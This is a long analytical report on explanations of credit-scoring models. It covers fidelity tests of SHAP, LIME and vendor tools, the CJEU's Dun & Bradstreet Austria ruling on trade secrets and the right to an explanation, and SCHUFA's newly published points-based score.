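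The companies' suggestions would have got 80% of applicants approved under the logistic regression, but only 36% under the XGBoost model and 27% under the large neural network. The higher rates often depended on unrealistic advice. One tool reached 100% on the logistic regression with four changes per applicant, but 52% of those changes were larger than any in the data. Another reached 98% on the XGBoost model by suggesting an average of 235 changes per applicant.

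The changes a company suggested often had little to do with the reasons it gave for the refusal. On the complex models, its list of changes and its list of reasons for the same applicant typically had one factor in common, and for more than a third of applicants they had none. The changes suggested by different companies overlapped even less.

These results may understate how much a person could improve her score. Paying down a card would lower its balance, its current rate of use and its average rate of use together, but the companies had little information about which factors move together. But someone who pays down a card by taking out a personal loan may not improve her score. Blattner and colleagues conclude that useful advice requires knowledge of cause and effect that the credit data can't supply.

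### Anonymous results and masked factors

The study replaces the companies' names with code names and changes the codes between its parts, so readers can't tell which company produced which result or follow one company from task to task. This may have made the companies more willing to take part, but a lender choosing a supplier can't use the study to rule any of them out.

The bureau also required the researchers to withhold the names of certain factors from the companies, which made it harder for the companies to apply their knowledge of lending. Partly for this reason, the study tests only the raw factors and not their translation into reason codes, a step that can still turn an accurate list into a misleading notice.

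The tools are also old, and the companies have had more than four years since the first release to change them. The credit models were less refined than those lenders use in production. The test methods have aged less than the tools because they don't depend on how a tool works internally.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can get around the lack of known true reasons by creating artificial data. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026), who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, built three artificial datasets with 20 factors each, only five or six of which affected the outcome. He trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods, including a new one of his own. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the true influences, where 1 is a perfect match.

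| Method | Weighted sum | Mainly curved relationships | Combinations of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's method | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

LIME did well where the true rule was a weighted sum and badly elsewhere, which fits the pattern in the FinRegLab study. SHAP did better, but when the outcome depended on combinations of factors, it assigned about half the total influence to factors that had no effect.

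That figure may overstate SHAP's errors. Katakam compared the attributions with the rule that generated the data, which isn't necessarily the rule the network learned. The network fitted its training data perfectly, including the random noise, so it may rely on some irrelevant factors. A faithful explanation would then include them. Katakam left out the cases the network got wrong, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. His comparison also uses only absolute values, so it can't show how much the sign matters.

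Katakam tested five methods on two real datasets, one on credit card defaults and the other on income. The test replaced the factors that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. The five methods scored almost the same, and none was best throughout. LIME came first on the credit data, and Katakam's own method came last on the income data. This test measures which factors matter across a whole dataset, so a method could do well on it and still give the wrong reasons for an individual refusal.

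### A vendor's test of its own product

Zest AI sells credit models together with the tool that explains them. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) describes the company's own validation method, which it based on the FinRegLab tests and extended to reason codes. The company replaces the values of all the factors behind one stated reason with values from approved borrowers, reruns the model and generates a new list of reasons. If the score improves and the reason drops off the list, the company counts the reason as validated.

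Its example is an applicant called Marie, who is refused mainly because of recent delinquencies. Replacing her delinquency figures with those of an approved borrower lowers her predicted risk from 58% to 27% and moves delinquencies off the top of the list of reasons. For one real model, the company reports that scores improved by an average of 15% to 53% across eight reasons, and that each reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking.

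Testing whole reason codes is an advance on the FinRegLab study, but the test is easy to pass. Approved borrowers tend to have better values on most factors, so substituting their values for the factors behind a reason would improve the score in many cases, even when the reason doesn't belong on the notice. The company reports no comparison with random, correlated or unlisted reasons. The drop in ranking is even weaker evidence, because if the tool measures influence against approved borrowers, a factor with an approved borrower's value will almost automatically receive an attribution close to zero. The results are also averages, which don't show how often a stated reason failed the test.

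Zest AI also cites the FinRegLab study in its favour. It says the study tested its technology, which extends SHAP, but the results are anonymous, so a buyer can't tell how the product scored. It adds that no other approach performed better on simple or complex models. This is true for the nearest-neighbour test but not for the perturbation test on the logistic regression, where the best LIME set lowered the predicted risk by 19 points and the best SHAP set by 17.

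### Whether a post-hoc account is the reason

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to post-hoc explanations in principle. In their analogy, a prisoner asks a court clerk why a judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he lacked one. The pattern is real, but the clerk does not know whether it influenced the judge. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and argue that they mislead people who want to act on them or challenge the decision.

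Their second example is an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to select applicants by test score and college grades. To explain a refusal, the school fits a straight line to the network's curved boundary between admission and refusal. According to the line, an applicant with a very high test score would need a grade average of only 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a better line for her, but that line would be wrong for someone else. Like Rudin, they prefer interpretable models, but they accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

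Babic and Cohen also consider a reply from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which need not be what caused it. On this view, a bank could truthfully cite an applicant's low income even if another factor had determined the model's decision. They answer that people who ask for a reason want to know what led to the decision. US credit law supports their position on this point, because it requires lenders to give the actual reasons.

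Zest AI answers the general objection in a white paper, without naming Babic and Cohen. It concedes that LIME explains an approximation of the model, but argues that its own methods work on the model itself. For decision trees, it uses an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues that calculates exact Shapley values without trying every combination of factors. It adds that lenders use computers and post-hoc methods to produce reason codes even for simple models, and that giving up complex models would make lending less accurate.

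The reply answers part of the objection. Babic and Cohen treat SHAP, like LIME, as a stand-in for the model, but exact Shapley values are not a stand-in. The clerk can only look at past decisions, whereas a SHAP tool can in effect submit the same case again with one fact changed. But exact calculation still doesn't settle which baseline to use or how to divide joint effects.

Of the two fidelity tests, the perturbation test better answers Babic and Cohen's objection. The clerk's explanation would pass the nearest-neighbour test, because the judge refused everyone else without a diploma that morning. It could fail the perturbation test, which would mean giving the prisoner a diploma and asking the judge to decide again. Signed SHAP passed the perturbation test on the complex models, so its lists were more than plausible stories, although the effects were small. The comparison with the clerk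 fits the LIME sets on the same models much better.

### What bank supervisors expect

From 2011, the main US guidance on checking models was SR 11-7, which advised banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own, and to obtain test results from the vendor. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach to third-party models as less prescriptive and more proportionate to risk.

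The new guidance is also easier to disregard. According to the FDIC's release, quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank that sends out inaccurate reasons because it never tested its tool could be criticised on those grounds.

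The agencies withdrew several related documents at the same time, including the 1997 guidance for examiners of credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Blattner and colleagues had cited that guidance to support the expectation that a lender should be able to defend each relationship in its model as a sensible indicator of default risk. The CFPB had already withdrawn its note on validating post-hoc methods in 2025, so banks now have more freedom to decide how thoroughly to test an explanation tool.

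The new guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out. A credit model made of decision trees would be covered, but a language model that turns attributions into a refusal letter apparently would not. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including the excluded types.

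A bank can run a serious test of a vendor's tool without its source code. The FinRegLab researchers measured fidelity from the lists of factors, the applicants' data and the credit models' scores, and a bank that can rerun its own model has all three. It could repeat the perturbation test on a sample of its refusals, using whole reason codes and comparing the stated reasons with random, correlated and unlisted ones. It could also train a small model on artificial data with a known rule and check whether the tool recovers that rule.

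The results would be better evidence that the bank understands the tool than a vendor's certificate, particularly if the bank recorded the tool's failures and how it dealt with them. Its staff should also be able to explain the settings behind the results. If they don't know whether the tool ranks factors by signed or absolute values, they can't rule out that some notices list an applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal.

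## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: trade secrets against the right to an explanation

A bank can test a vendor's explanation tool by rerunning its own credit model, but the person whom the model scored can't. The firm that owns the model may also refuse to describe it, claiming that the method is a trade secret. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her ask for information about the logic behind an automated decision, a right that US credit law lacks. The leading ruling on how much information she must receive is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, issued on 27 February 2025 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

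### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

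D&B had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had concluded the opposite from D&B's assessment.

Even a true statement that two factors have equal weight can mislead, because weights are almost uninformative without the range of values each factor can take. Suppose a score adds up two values with equal weight, one for age and one for address. If the age values run from 45 to 55 and the address values from 0 to 100, a different address can change the score by up to 100 points, while a different age can change it by no more than 10.

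In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had breached the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information, or at least to justify withholding it. The decision became final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's application because it thought D&B had done enough. CK challenged the rejection before Vienna's administrative court.

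When it referred the case to the CJEU, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) explained that an Austrian enforcement order must describe the required act so exactly that nobody can doubt whether the firm has performed it. A firm that does not comply owes a daily penalty until it does. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is much too vague for this purpose, so the court asked a university professor to specify what information D&B had to provide.

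### What the expert wanted her to have

The expert listed four things that CK would need in order to follow the calculation:

- the personal data about her that D&B had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

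For each factor, he also wanted D&B to state the lowest and highest possible values, and the nearest point at which different data would have given CK a different value. To support these extracts, D&B would have to supply the complete tables that convert data into values.

These items would let CK recalculate her score, but not verify that D&B had calculated it that way. Suppose her score is 40 and D&B says that her age contributed 20 points, her address 10 and her payment history 10. If the true figures were 5, 30 and 5, the total would be the same. Another person's score could expose the false account. Someone with the same age and payment history, but an address worth no points, would score 30 under D&B's stated figures and 10 under the true ones.

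The expert therefore asked for other people's scores as well. D&B would have to list every score it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, and say when and to whom it had supplied each one. If the list had fewer than 100 scores, D&B would have to extend the period. It could document all the cases in full, or ask the court to select at least 25. It would have to justify every result that departed from the stated formula, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to D&B's systems.

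A firm that picks its own examples can choose ones that support its account, so it matters that the court picks them instead. The recipients' names also matter because a court could ask the recipients what score they had received.

### A right to an explanation

Two provisions of the GDPR determine what CK can demand. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to learn that such decision-making exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic, significance and likely consequences.

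The duty falls on the controller, the firm or authority that decides why and how it processes personal data. In an earlier German case, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it. CK could therefore send her request to D&B, which knew how it had calculated the score, as well as to the phone operator.

The CJEU first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information must be useful, and the Romanian word suggests that it must be relevant. The English and German words suggest that it must be both intelligible and of some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people contest automated decisions, something they can hardly do without understanding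 the reasons for them.

From this, the CJEU derived a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result. Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who proposed counterfactual explanations, had argued in another 2017 paper, written with Luciano Floridi, that it did not.

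The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU ruled that a firm can't meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. The firm must make clear to the person which of her data it used, however complex the system is. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term.

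The CJEU also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone operator's refusal. If D&B had failed to send her the profile it had prepared for the operator, she could demand it under her general right of access to her data. If the two results really differed, D&B had to explain the difference, including how it had arrived at the result that led to the refusal.

The ruling gives CK only some of what the expert thought she needed.

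| What the expert asked for | What the CJEU's ruling provides |
|---|---|
| Her personal data | Access to the data, and an explanation of which data D&B used |
| The formula | Not necessarily; a complex formula alone would not be enough |
| The value for each factor | No express rule |
| The intervals | No express rule, but the effect of different data on the result may be a sufficient explanation |
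| Other people's scores | An authority or court decides whether she may see any of them |

### The question about checking

The Vienna court had also asked, in question 3(a), whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can establish that it is accurate, meaning that the decision really rested on what the firm told her. D&B's answer to CK had given the court reason to worry that a firm could otherwise send false information, which would make the right useless.

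The CJEU combined this question with two others and rephrased them as whether a person can demand an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied. It answered that she can demand an explanation of them in a concise and intelligible form. The answer omits the word "exhaustive" and includes nothing about checking whether the explanation is true.

The CJEU noted that people must be able to verify the personal data on which a decision rests, but it based this on the general right of access to data, not on the right to an explanation. CK can use the right of access to find out whether D&B has the wrong date of birth for her, but not whether her date of birth affected the score, or by how much.

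A firm that gives a false explanation breaches the GDPR, because it has to describe what it actually did. But the CJEU didn't say that an explanation must give the recipient enough information to tell whether it is true.

Before the CJEU rules, an advocate general may publish an independent opinion that doesn't bind the judges. In his 2024 opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour wrote that the information must be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy and to verify that the method and criteria led to the result. The judges adopted the passage immediately before this one, on the right to an explanation, but did not repeat the verification requirement.

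Firms can read this omission as a rejection, since the judges had the question and a proposed answer before them. People seeking an explanation can reply that the judges want them to be able to contest decisions effectively, which they can't do if a firm has misled them. The judgment does not stop a national court from demanding information that the recipient can check, but it gives firms little reason to provide it without being asked.

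Advocate General Richard de la Tour proposed that firms should not have to disclose their algorithms, because people without technical training couldn't understand them. But without the formula, few people could confirm that the method led to the result. He expected firms to describe the criteria and their weighting, and suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help. If a check required confidential information, an authority or court would have to see it first.

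### Whether CK could check a counterfactual

Counterfactuals suit the CJEU's ruling well because they are short, easy to understand and disclose little about the model. Suppose D&B told CK, "If you had lived at your address for five years instead of two, your score would have been high enough." An auditor could test this statement by changing one entry and running the model again. CK has no access to the model, so she would have to wait three years and ask for a new score. By then, her other data will have changed and D&B may have changed its formula.

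The statement would also be compatible with very different models. If CK's score was 40 and the pass mark was 50, it would mean that three more years were worth at least 10 points. They might be worth 10 points in a model where her payment history counts for much more, or 60 in a model where length of residence almost entirely determines the score. CK also couldn't tell from the statement whether it was true.

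CK could test D&B's statement by looking for someone who resembles her in every relevant respect but has lived at the same address for five years. If that person had failed to reach the pass mark, the statement would be in doubt, unless the formula had changed in the meantime. But like the expert's comparison list, this test requires other people's data, which CK has no automatic right to see.

D&B may not be able to tell CK what would have got her the contract. A scoring firm knows how different data would change its score, but it may not know which score the phone operator required. In that case, CK would have to combine information from both firms, and she could still lack an answer even if each firm explained its own part accurately.

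A counterfactual could nonetheless reveal a contradiction in CK's case. D&B had told her that her credit standing was very good. If it now told her what would have made her creditworthy, the two statements could hardly describe the same profile. She needs only the firm's own statements to check this, though if they agreed, that wouldn't prove either was true.

The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could, among other possibilities, find counterfactual information sufficient for profiling of this kind, so firms also have no guarantee that it will be enough. D&B would still have to explain any difference between the two results.

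### Showing the secret to a court

The CJEU ruled that a firm that regards part of the required information as a trade secret must give that information to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data.

Under an Austrian provision, people had, as a rule, no right of access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state can't fix the balance between access and secrecy in advance. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not lead a firm to refuse all information, but the preamble doesn't specify how much the firm must disclose.

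The Vienna court had listed items that a person should receive even if the firm claimed a trade secret, including the input data, the factors and the influence of each factor on the score. The CJEU did not set such a minimum. It also did not say how CK could defend her position if only the court saw the formula, although the Vienna court had asked about this too.

The EU directive on trade secrets offers one possible model. In lawsuits over the theft or misuse of a secret, judges can restrict who sees documents and attends hearings, but must admit at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers. Everyone admitted must keep the secret. If a court adopted a similar rule for requests under the GDPR, CK or someone acting for her could examine the formula without making it public. The CJEU quoted these rules but didn't say whether they apply to cases like hers.

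The ruling also leaves unclear whether the authority or court that receives the trade secret has to check the explanation against it. The Vienna court had asked whether it could examine the confidential material to establish that D&B's information was accurate, but the CJEU's answer concerns how much CK may see. An authority can check accuracy, since the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its work, but the ruling doesn't oblige it to recalculate any scores. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that could confirm a calculation without revealing the model.

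### The case for secrecy

A scoring firm has to collect data, test factors and wait years to see who repays. A competitor who obtained the formula and the conversion tables could copy the result at almost no cost. Under the expert's proposal, D&B would have had to disclose the complete tables in response to a single request, so a competitor could have obtained them by having one employee with a credit file ask for them. D&B therefore had a real interest in limiting disclosure, even though the information it gave CK was plainly inadequate.

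Firms also fear that people will manipulate their scores. How serious this risk is depends on the factor. CK can't change her date of birth, but someone who knew which districts scored well might give a relative's address. If the factor is paying bills on time, people who try to improve their score are doing what creditors want. A firm that applied this objection consistently would also have to reject counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested, because they too tell people which change would help them.

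The interests of other customers are harder to dismiss. The expert's list would have revealed the financial standing of at least 25 people and which firms had asked about them. Removing these people's names would offer little protection if their dates of birth and addresses remained, and CK would need those details to recalculate their scores.

Richard de la Tour thought that conflicts over trade secrets would be rare, because people have no right to technical details they can't understand. This is plausible if someone only wants to understand a decision. The conflict is much more serious when she wants to check whether the explanation is true, because the most useful evidence, such as the conversion tables and other people's scores, is also the most sensitive.

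### The case against balancing each claim separately

The Vienna court saw a serious drawback in confidential review, because the affected person may be unable to check or contest details that only a judge sees. She would also be arguing about the relevance of material she hadn't seen, against a firm that knew its contents.

Case-by-case balancing also takes time, which favours the firm because few people will pursue a request for years over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the final decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the Vienna court still had to determine what D&B had to tell her. Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) also suspended at least one other complaint until the CJEU had decided.

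Legal commentators have also pointed to the extra work for authorities. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how firms should consult the authorities. A firm might have to submit its trade secrets as soon as it refuses part of a request, or only after the person complains. In the second case, a firm can withhold information from everyone who doesn't complain.

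A fixed minimum would reduce these problems, because people would know in advance what no firm could withhold. But it would be hard to design one for every kind of system, and a list written for a scorecard with ten factors might be useless for a large neural network. Authorities could get part of the same benefit by reusing their findings about a scorecard for everyone the firm scored with it, instead of examining it again for each person.

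### Secret scores in two US courts

Two American cases show other ways a court can treat a secret score. Both concerned public bodies, which, unlike a private phone company, must respect the constitutional right to due process.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose pre-sentence report included risk scores from COMPAS. Loomis had argued that he couldn't establish whether the scores were accurate because the developer refused to disclose how the tool weighted its factors. The court rejected his challenge partly because he had been able to check the answers and criminal records that went into the assessment. It required future reports to warn judges about the secret weighting and the tool's other limitations. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

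The ability to check the inputs thus answered much of Loomis's complaint. The CJEU treated the accuracy of personal data and the explanation of the result as separate matters, which gives CK a better claim than Loomis had to learn how D&B used her data. But she may not be much better off than he was on verification, because the right of verification the CJEU expressly confirmed also concerns the inputs.

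A federal court in Texas treated secrecy as a more serious problem in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017). The school district evaluated teachers using scores from a private company's software, and could dismiss them based on those scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The judge held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

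He didn't think the company would have to reveal its secrets if the teachers won. Instead, the district would have to stop using the scores for such decisions. The parties later settled. Barring the use of a score avoids the balancing that the CJEU requires, but it depends on the court's power over the body that uses the score. The expert's failure also suggests that access to D&B's systems, the last resort in Vienna if the documents left doubts, might not resolve them.

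### What Austria has done since

The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide what D&B must give CK, and no resulting order appears to be public. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), said in a circular to the trade association for credit agencies that it would apply the ruling immediately. It said a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, because the explanation must address the individual case. Firms that claim a trade secret must be ready to give the information to the authority, and those that fail to inform people or cooperate may face fines.

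The authority suggested counterfactuals as one possible form of explanation and offered to discuss a code of conduct with the industry. The code could settle questions that the CJEU left open, such as whether firms must state each factor's influence. The circular doesn't settle them or specify how the authority would check an explanation.

Firms can't necessarily end a dispute by supplying more information later. One firm that had done so argued before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, that the appeal had become pointless. According to the headnote of the court's December 2025 decision, *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), the data protection authority objected that even the expanded answer fell short of Article 15(1)(h), so the court could not treat the dispute as over without examining how far the right extends.

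In the same ruling, the court also made the right harder to invoke by rejecting the view that a person can demand an explanation merely because an automated decision might have affected her. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed this in the case of a man who had sent a request to a credit agency in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court found that the company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments after a poor rating, and considered this sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision in June 2026 because the lower court hadn't established that an automated decision had actually affected him.

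This interpretation fits the link between Articles 15 and 22, though the GDPR requires information "at least" in cases of automated decision-making, which could allow a broader right. Under it, people need evidence of a decision before they can demand an explanation of the score behind it. CK had that evidence because the phone operator had refused her, citing her credit standing. A customer who isn't offered payment by invoice in an online shop may not know that a decision took place, and the shop, not the credit agency, holds the record that would prove it.

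## The SCHUFA score: from a secret formula to one people can recompute

In March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, introduced a new score and published a points table on its website, of the kind that the expert in CK's case had wanted from D&B.

SCHUFA is a private credit agency in Wiesbaden that by its own count holds data on about 68 million people. *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that it has around 10,000 contract partners. Banks, card companies and other partners supply it with data, and businesses such as banks and online shops ask it how likely a customer is to pay.

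The old formula used about 250 criteria, and SCHUFA kept it as a trade secret. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), a person who asked might receive a basic score of 99.62% and a rough description of the method, such as "logistic regression", but not a list of the entries that counted or their weights. SCHUFA also calculated separate scores for different industries. In Blasek's example, banks would receive a score of 9955 and mail-order companies 9988 for the same person.

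### When a score counts as a decision

The 2023 ruling that changed SCHUFA's legal position, case C-634/21, began with a refused loan. According to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?*, a lender turned a woman down because her SCHUFA rating was too poor. She asked SCHUFA for her data and received only the score and general information about how it was calculated. She went to court, and the Wiesbaden Administrative Court referred the case to the CJEU.

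The dispute was about who had made the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, another Netzpolitik article, describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and the bank decided. On that view, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied only to the bank, which usually didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

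On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's customers, such as banks, give the score a decisive role in granting credit. The GDPR's limits on such decisions then apply to SCHUFA too, and a person can ask it about the logic behind the score. But both depend on how heavily the bank relied on the score, which a refused customer can't see.

### Twelve criteria and one person's points

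SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and, according to SCHUFA, ranges from 100 to 999. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* gives a range of 0 to 999 and lists the consumer's age among the criteria, but neither matches SCHUFA's own pages. The scale starts at 100 because even someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points for payment history. If the default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead tells companies requesting one that a payment problem exists.

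Suppose a woman moved house eight months ago and is still repaying an instalment loan. Over the past year, she has applied for one new credit card, and two companies outside banking have checked her credit. The table shows her points for nine of the twelve criteria.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
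| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 6 years | 59 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Reported to SCHUFA | 38 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | Instalment loan still open | 0 |
| Total for these nine | 100–836 | | 569 |

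The other three criteria cover her newest credit line, any instalment loans she took out in the past year, and the longest remaining term of her loans. They account for the remaining 163 points, so her score lies between 569 and 732.

Unlike CK, she can now confirm which of her data counted, and by how much, by adding up her points and comparing the total with the score in her SCHUFA account. A false account of the calculation would be hard to sustain because SCHUFA applies the same table to everyone, and if the published values were invented, other people would soon find that their totals didn't match their scores.

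She can also work out how her score would differ in other circumstances without asking SCHUFA. Without the card application, she would have 35 more points. Once she has repaid her loan, her credit status will give her 19 points, according to SCHUFA. She would lose 31 points for a third inquiry from a shop or phone company, unless it came within 28 days of another, because SCHUFA counts inquiries that close together only once.

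The score is a plain sum, so there are no joint effects to divide among the criteria, and SCHUFA doesn't need SHAP or LIME to explain it. Which criterion counts as the main reason for a low score still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the highest possible points for each of the nine criteria, the woman loses the most points, 88, for her recent move.

### What outsiders can now criticise

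Publishing the points also lets people who aren't customers examine the formula. Payment history matters less than its maximum of 264 points suggests, because everyone who has a score gets at least 100 of them. A settled default can therefore lower a score by at most 164 points. Someone who has never missed a payment still loses 216 points if they have three inquiries or new contracts for accounts and cards, and four inquiries from outside banking.

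SCHUFA says it has reduced the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. This is roughly consistent with the table, where inquiries account for 216 of 999 points, or about 22%. They account for 24% of the 899 points that can vary between people with a score.

Some of the effects are surprising. Under SCHUFA's figures for the age of an address, a person who moves after twenty years loses 94 points, not much less than the 112 she would lose for a default she settled two years ago. A person who takes out a first credit card also loses points. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no card, none to those whose first card is less than six months old, and 23 after a year. If the application is also her only one of the year, she loses another 35 points under SCHUFA's criterion for accounts and cards, for a total of 59.

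The table also shows how far the score favours older people, although age isn't a criterion. Someone who took out her first credit card at 18 would be 33 before she had the full 81 points for it. SCHUFA gives the full 69 points for the oldest bank contract only after 20 years, so if she signed hers at 18 too, she would be 38. How long someone has had a card or contract may predict repayment well, but a young applicant with a spotless record can't earn the points any faster.

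Adding up the points doesn't show why SCHUFA chose them. SCHUFA explains that people with property loans default less often because banks check them closely and their finances are usually stable. This is a reason to award points, but not to award 55 instead of 30. The correlation may also be poor evidence of the effect of borrowing. Read literally, the rule would take the 55 points away from a family that had paid off its mortgage. To test the weights, an outsider would need the repayment histories of many people, which aren't on SCHUFA's website.

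### Rudin's argument and the price of simplicity

The new score is close to the kind of model that Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. She uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to follow and for models that their owners keep secret. Besides arguing that a post-hoc explanation can't fully match a complex model, she points out that a firm can profit from keeping its model secret while the model's errors harm other people.

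The old SCHUFA score's secrecy was probably a larger problem than its complexity. If it was a logistic regression, as Blasek's slides suggest, it was a weighted formula that statisticians could read, though nobody could have added up its 250 criteria by hand. SCHUFA could have published the old weights, but instead it cut the number of criteria and disclosed the points. Only the disclosure was strictly necessary for outsiders to check the calculation.

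Rudin also argues that accuracy is a weaker reason to use complex models than it seems. For many datasets, a large number of models predict about equally well, so there is probably at least one that people can understand, although finding it may take considerable work. An interpretable model also lets staff notice faulty data and improve the model, which can make the final system more accurate. She proposes that firms shouldn't use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require firms selling a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

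In credit, however, complex models often do predict better, as the XGBoost model did in the FinRegLab study. A lender with a weaker model refuses more people who would have repaid, or accepts more who won't, and other borrowers may pay for the losses through higher interest. But the XGBoost model also used many more factors than the logistic regression, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more complex model and how much from the additional data.

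Any loss of accuracy in the new SCHUFA score would more likely come from the data it leaves out. The score uses twelve criteria with a few steps each, so many different people are scored alike. A customer with two inquiries from outside banking gets 71 points, whether the inquiries came from ordering shoes or signing a phone contract. The older formula could have used such details, but they may not have improved its predictions.

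In its descriptions of the criteria, SCHUFA cites statistics on payment problems but doesn't say how accurately the total score predicts default. Without that figure, neither side can use the new score as evidence. SCHUFA could settle the matter by calculating the old and new scores for the same people on the same date and reporting how well each separated those who later defaulted from those who didn't, which is essentially Rudin's weaker rule.

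SCHUFA notes that its score is only part of the data banks use in a credit check. If the simple score does predict less well, a bank could compensate by feeding it into a complex model of its own, together with income and account data. The customer could then recompute the score but not the bank's decision, which would undo some of the benefit of the simple score.

### Wrong entries and unknown pass marks

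People who recompute their score can see which entries SCHUFA used and can often tell whether they are right. If the woman had lived at her address for five years, she could tell from the 6 points that there was an error, which a single percentage would have hidden. She would still have to get it corrected. In one complaint to consumer advisers, a man said that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he supplied an official certificate of registration, which he would have had to pay for.

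The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), analysed cases that advisers recorded between March and May 2026. Consumers reported that their ratings had dropped, sometimes sharply, when SCHUFA changed the system, although their behaviour and finances had stayed the same. The analysis can't show how common this was, because it relies on individual accounts. A drop isn't necessarily a mistake, since a new formula can rate the same data differently. Customers can check the new total, but they can't work out why it differs from the old one, because they never learned how SCHUFA calculated the old one.

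SCHUFA gives no score to people with an open default, minors, or people it has too little data on, so they have no score to recompute. An adult who has recently arrived in Germany may have an empty file, which the points table can't help with.

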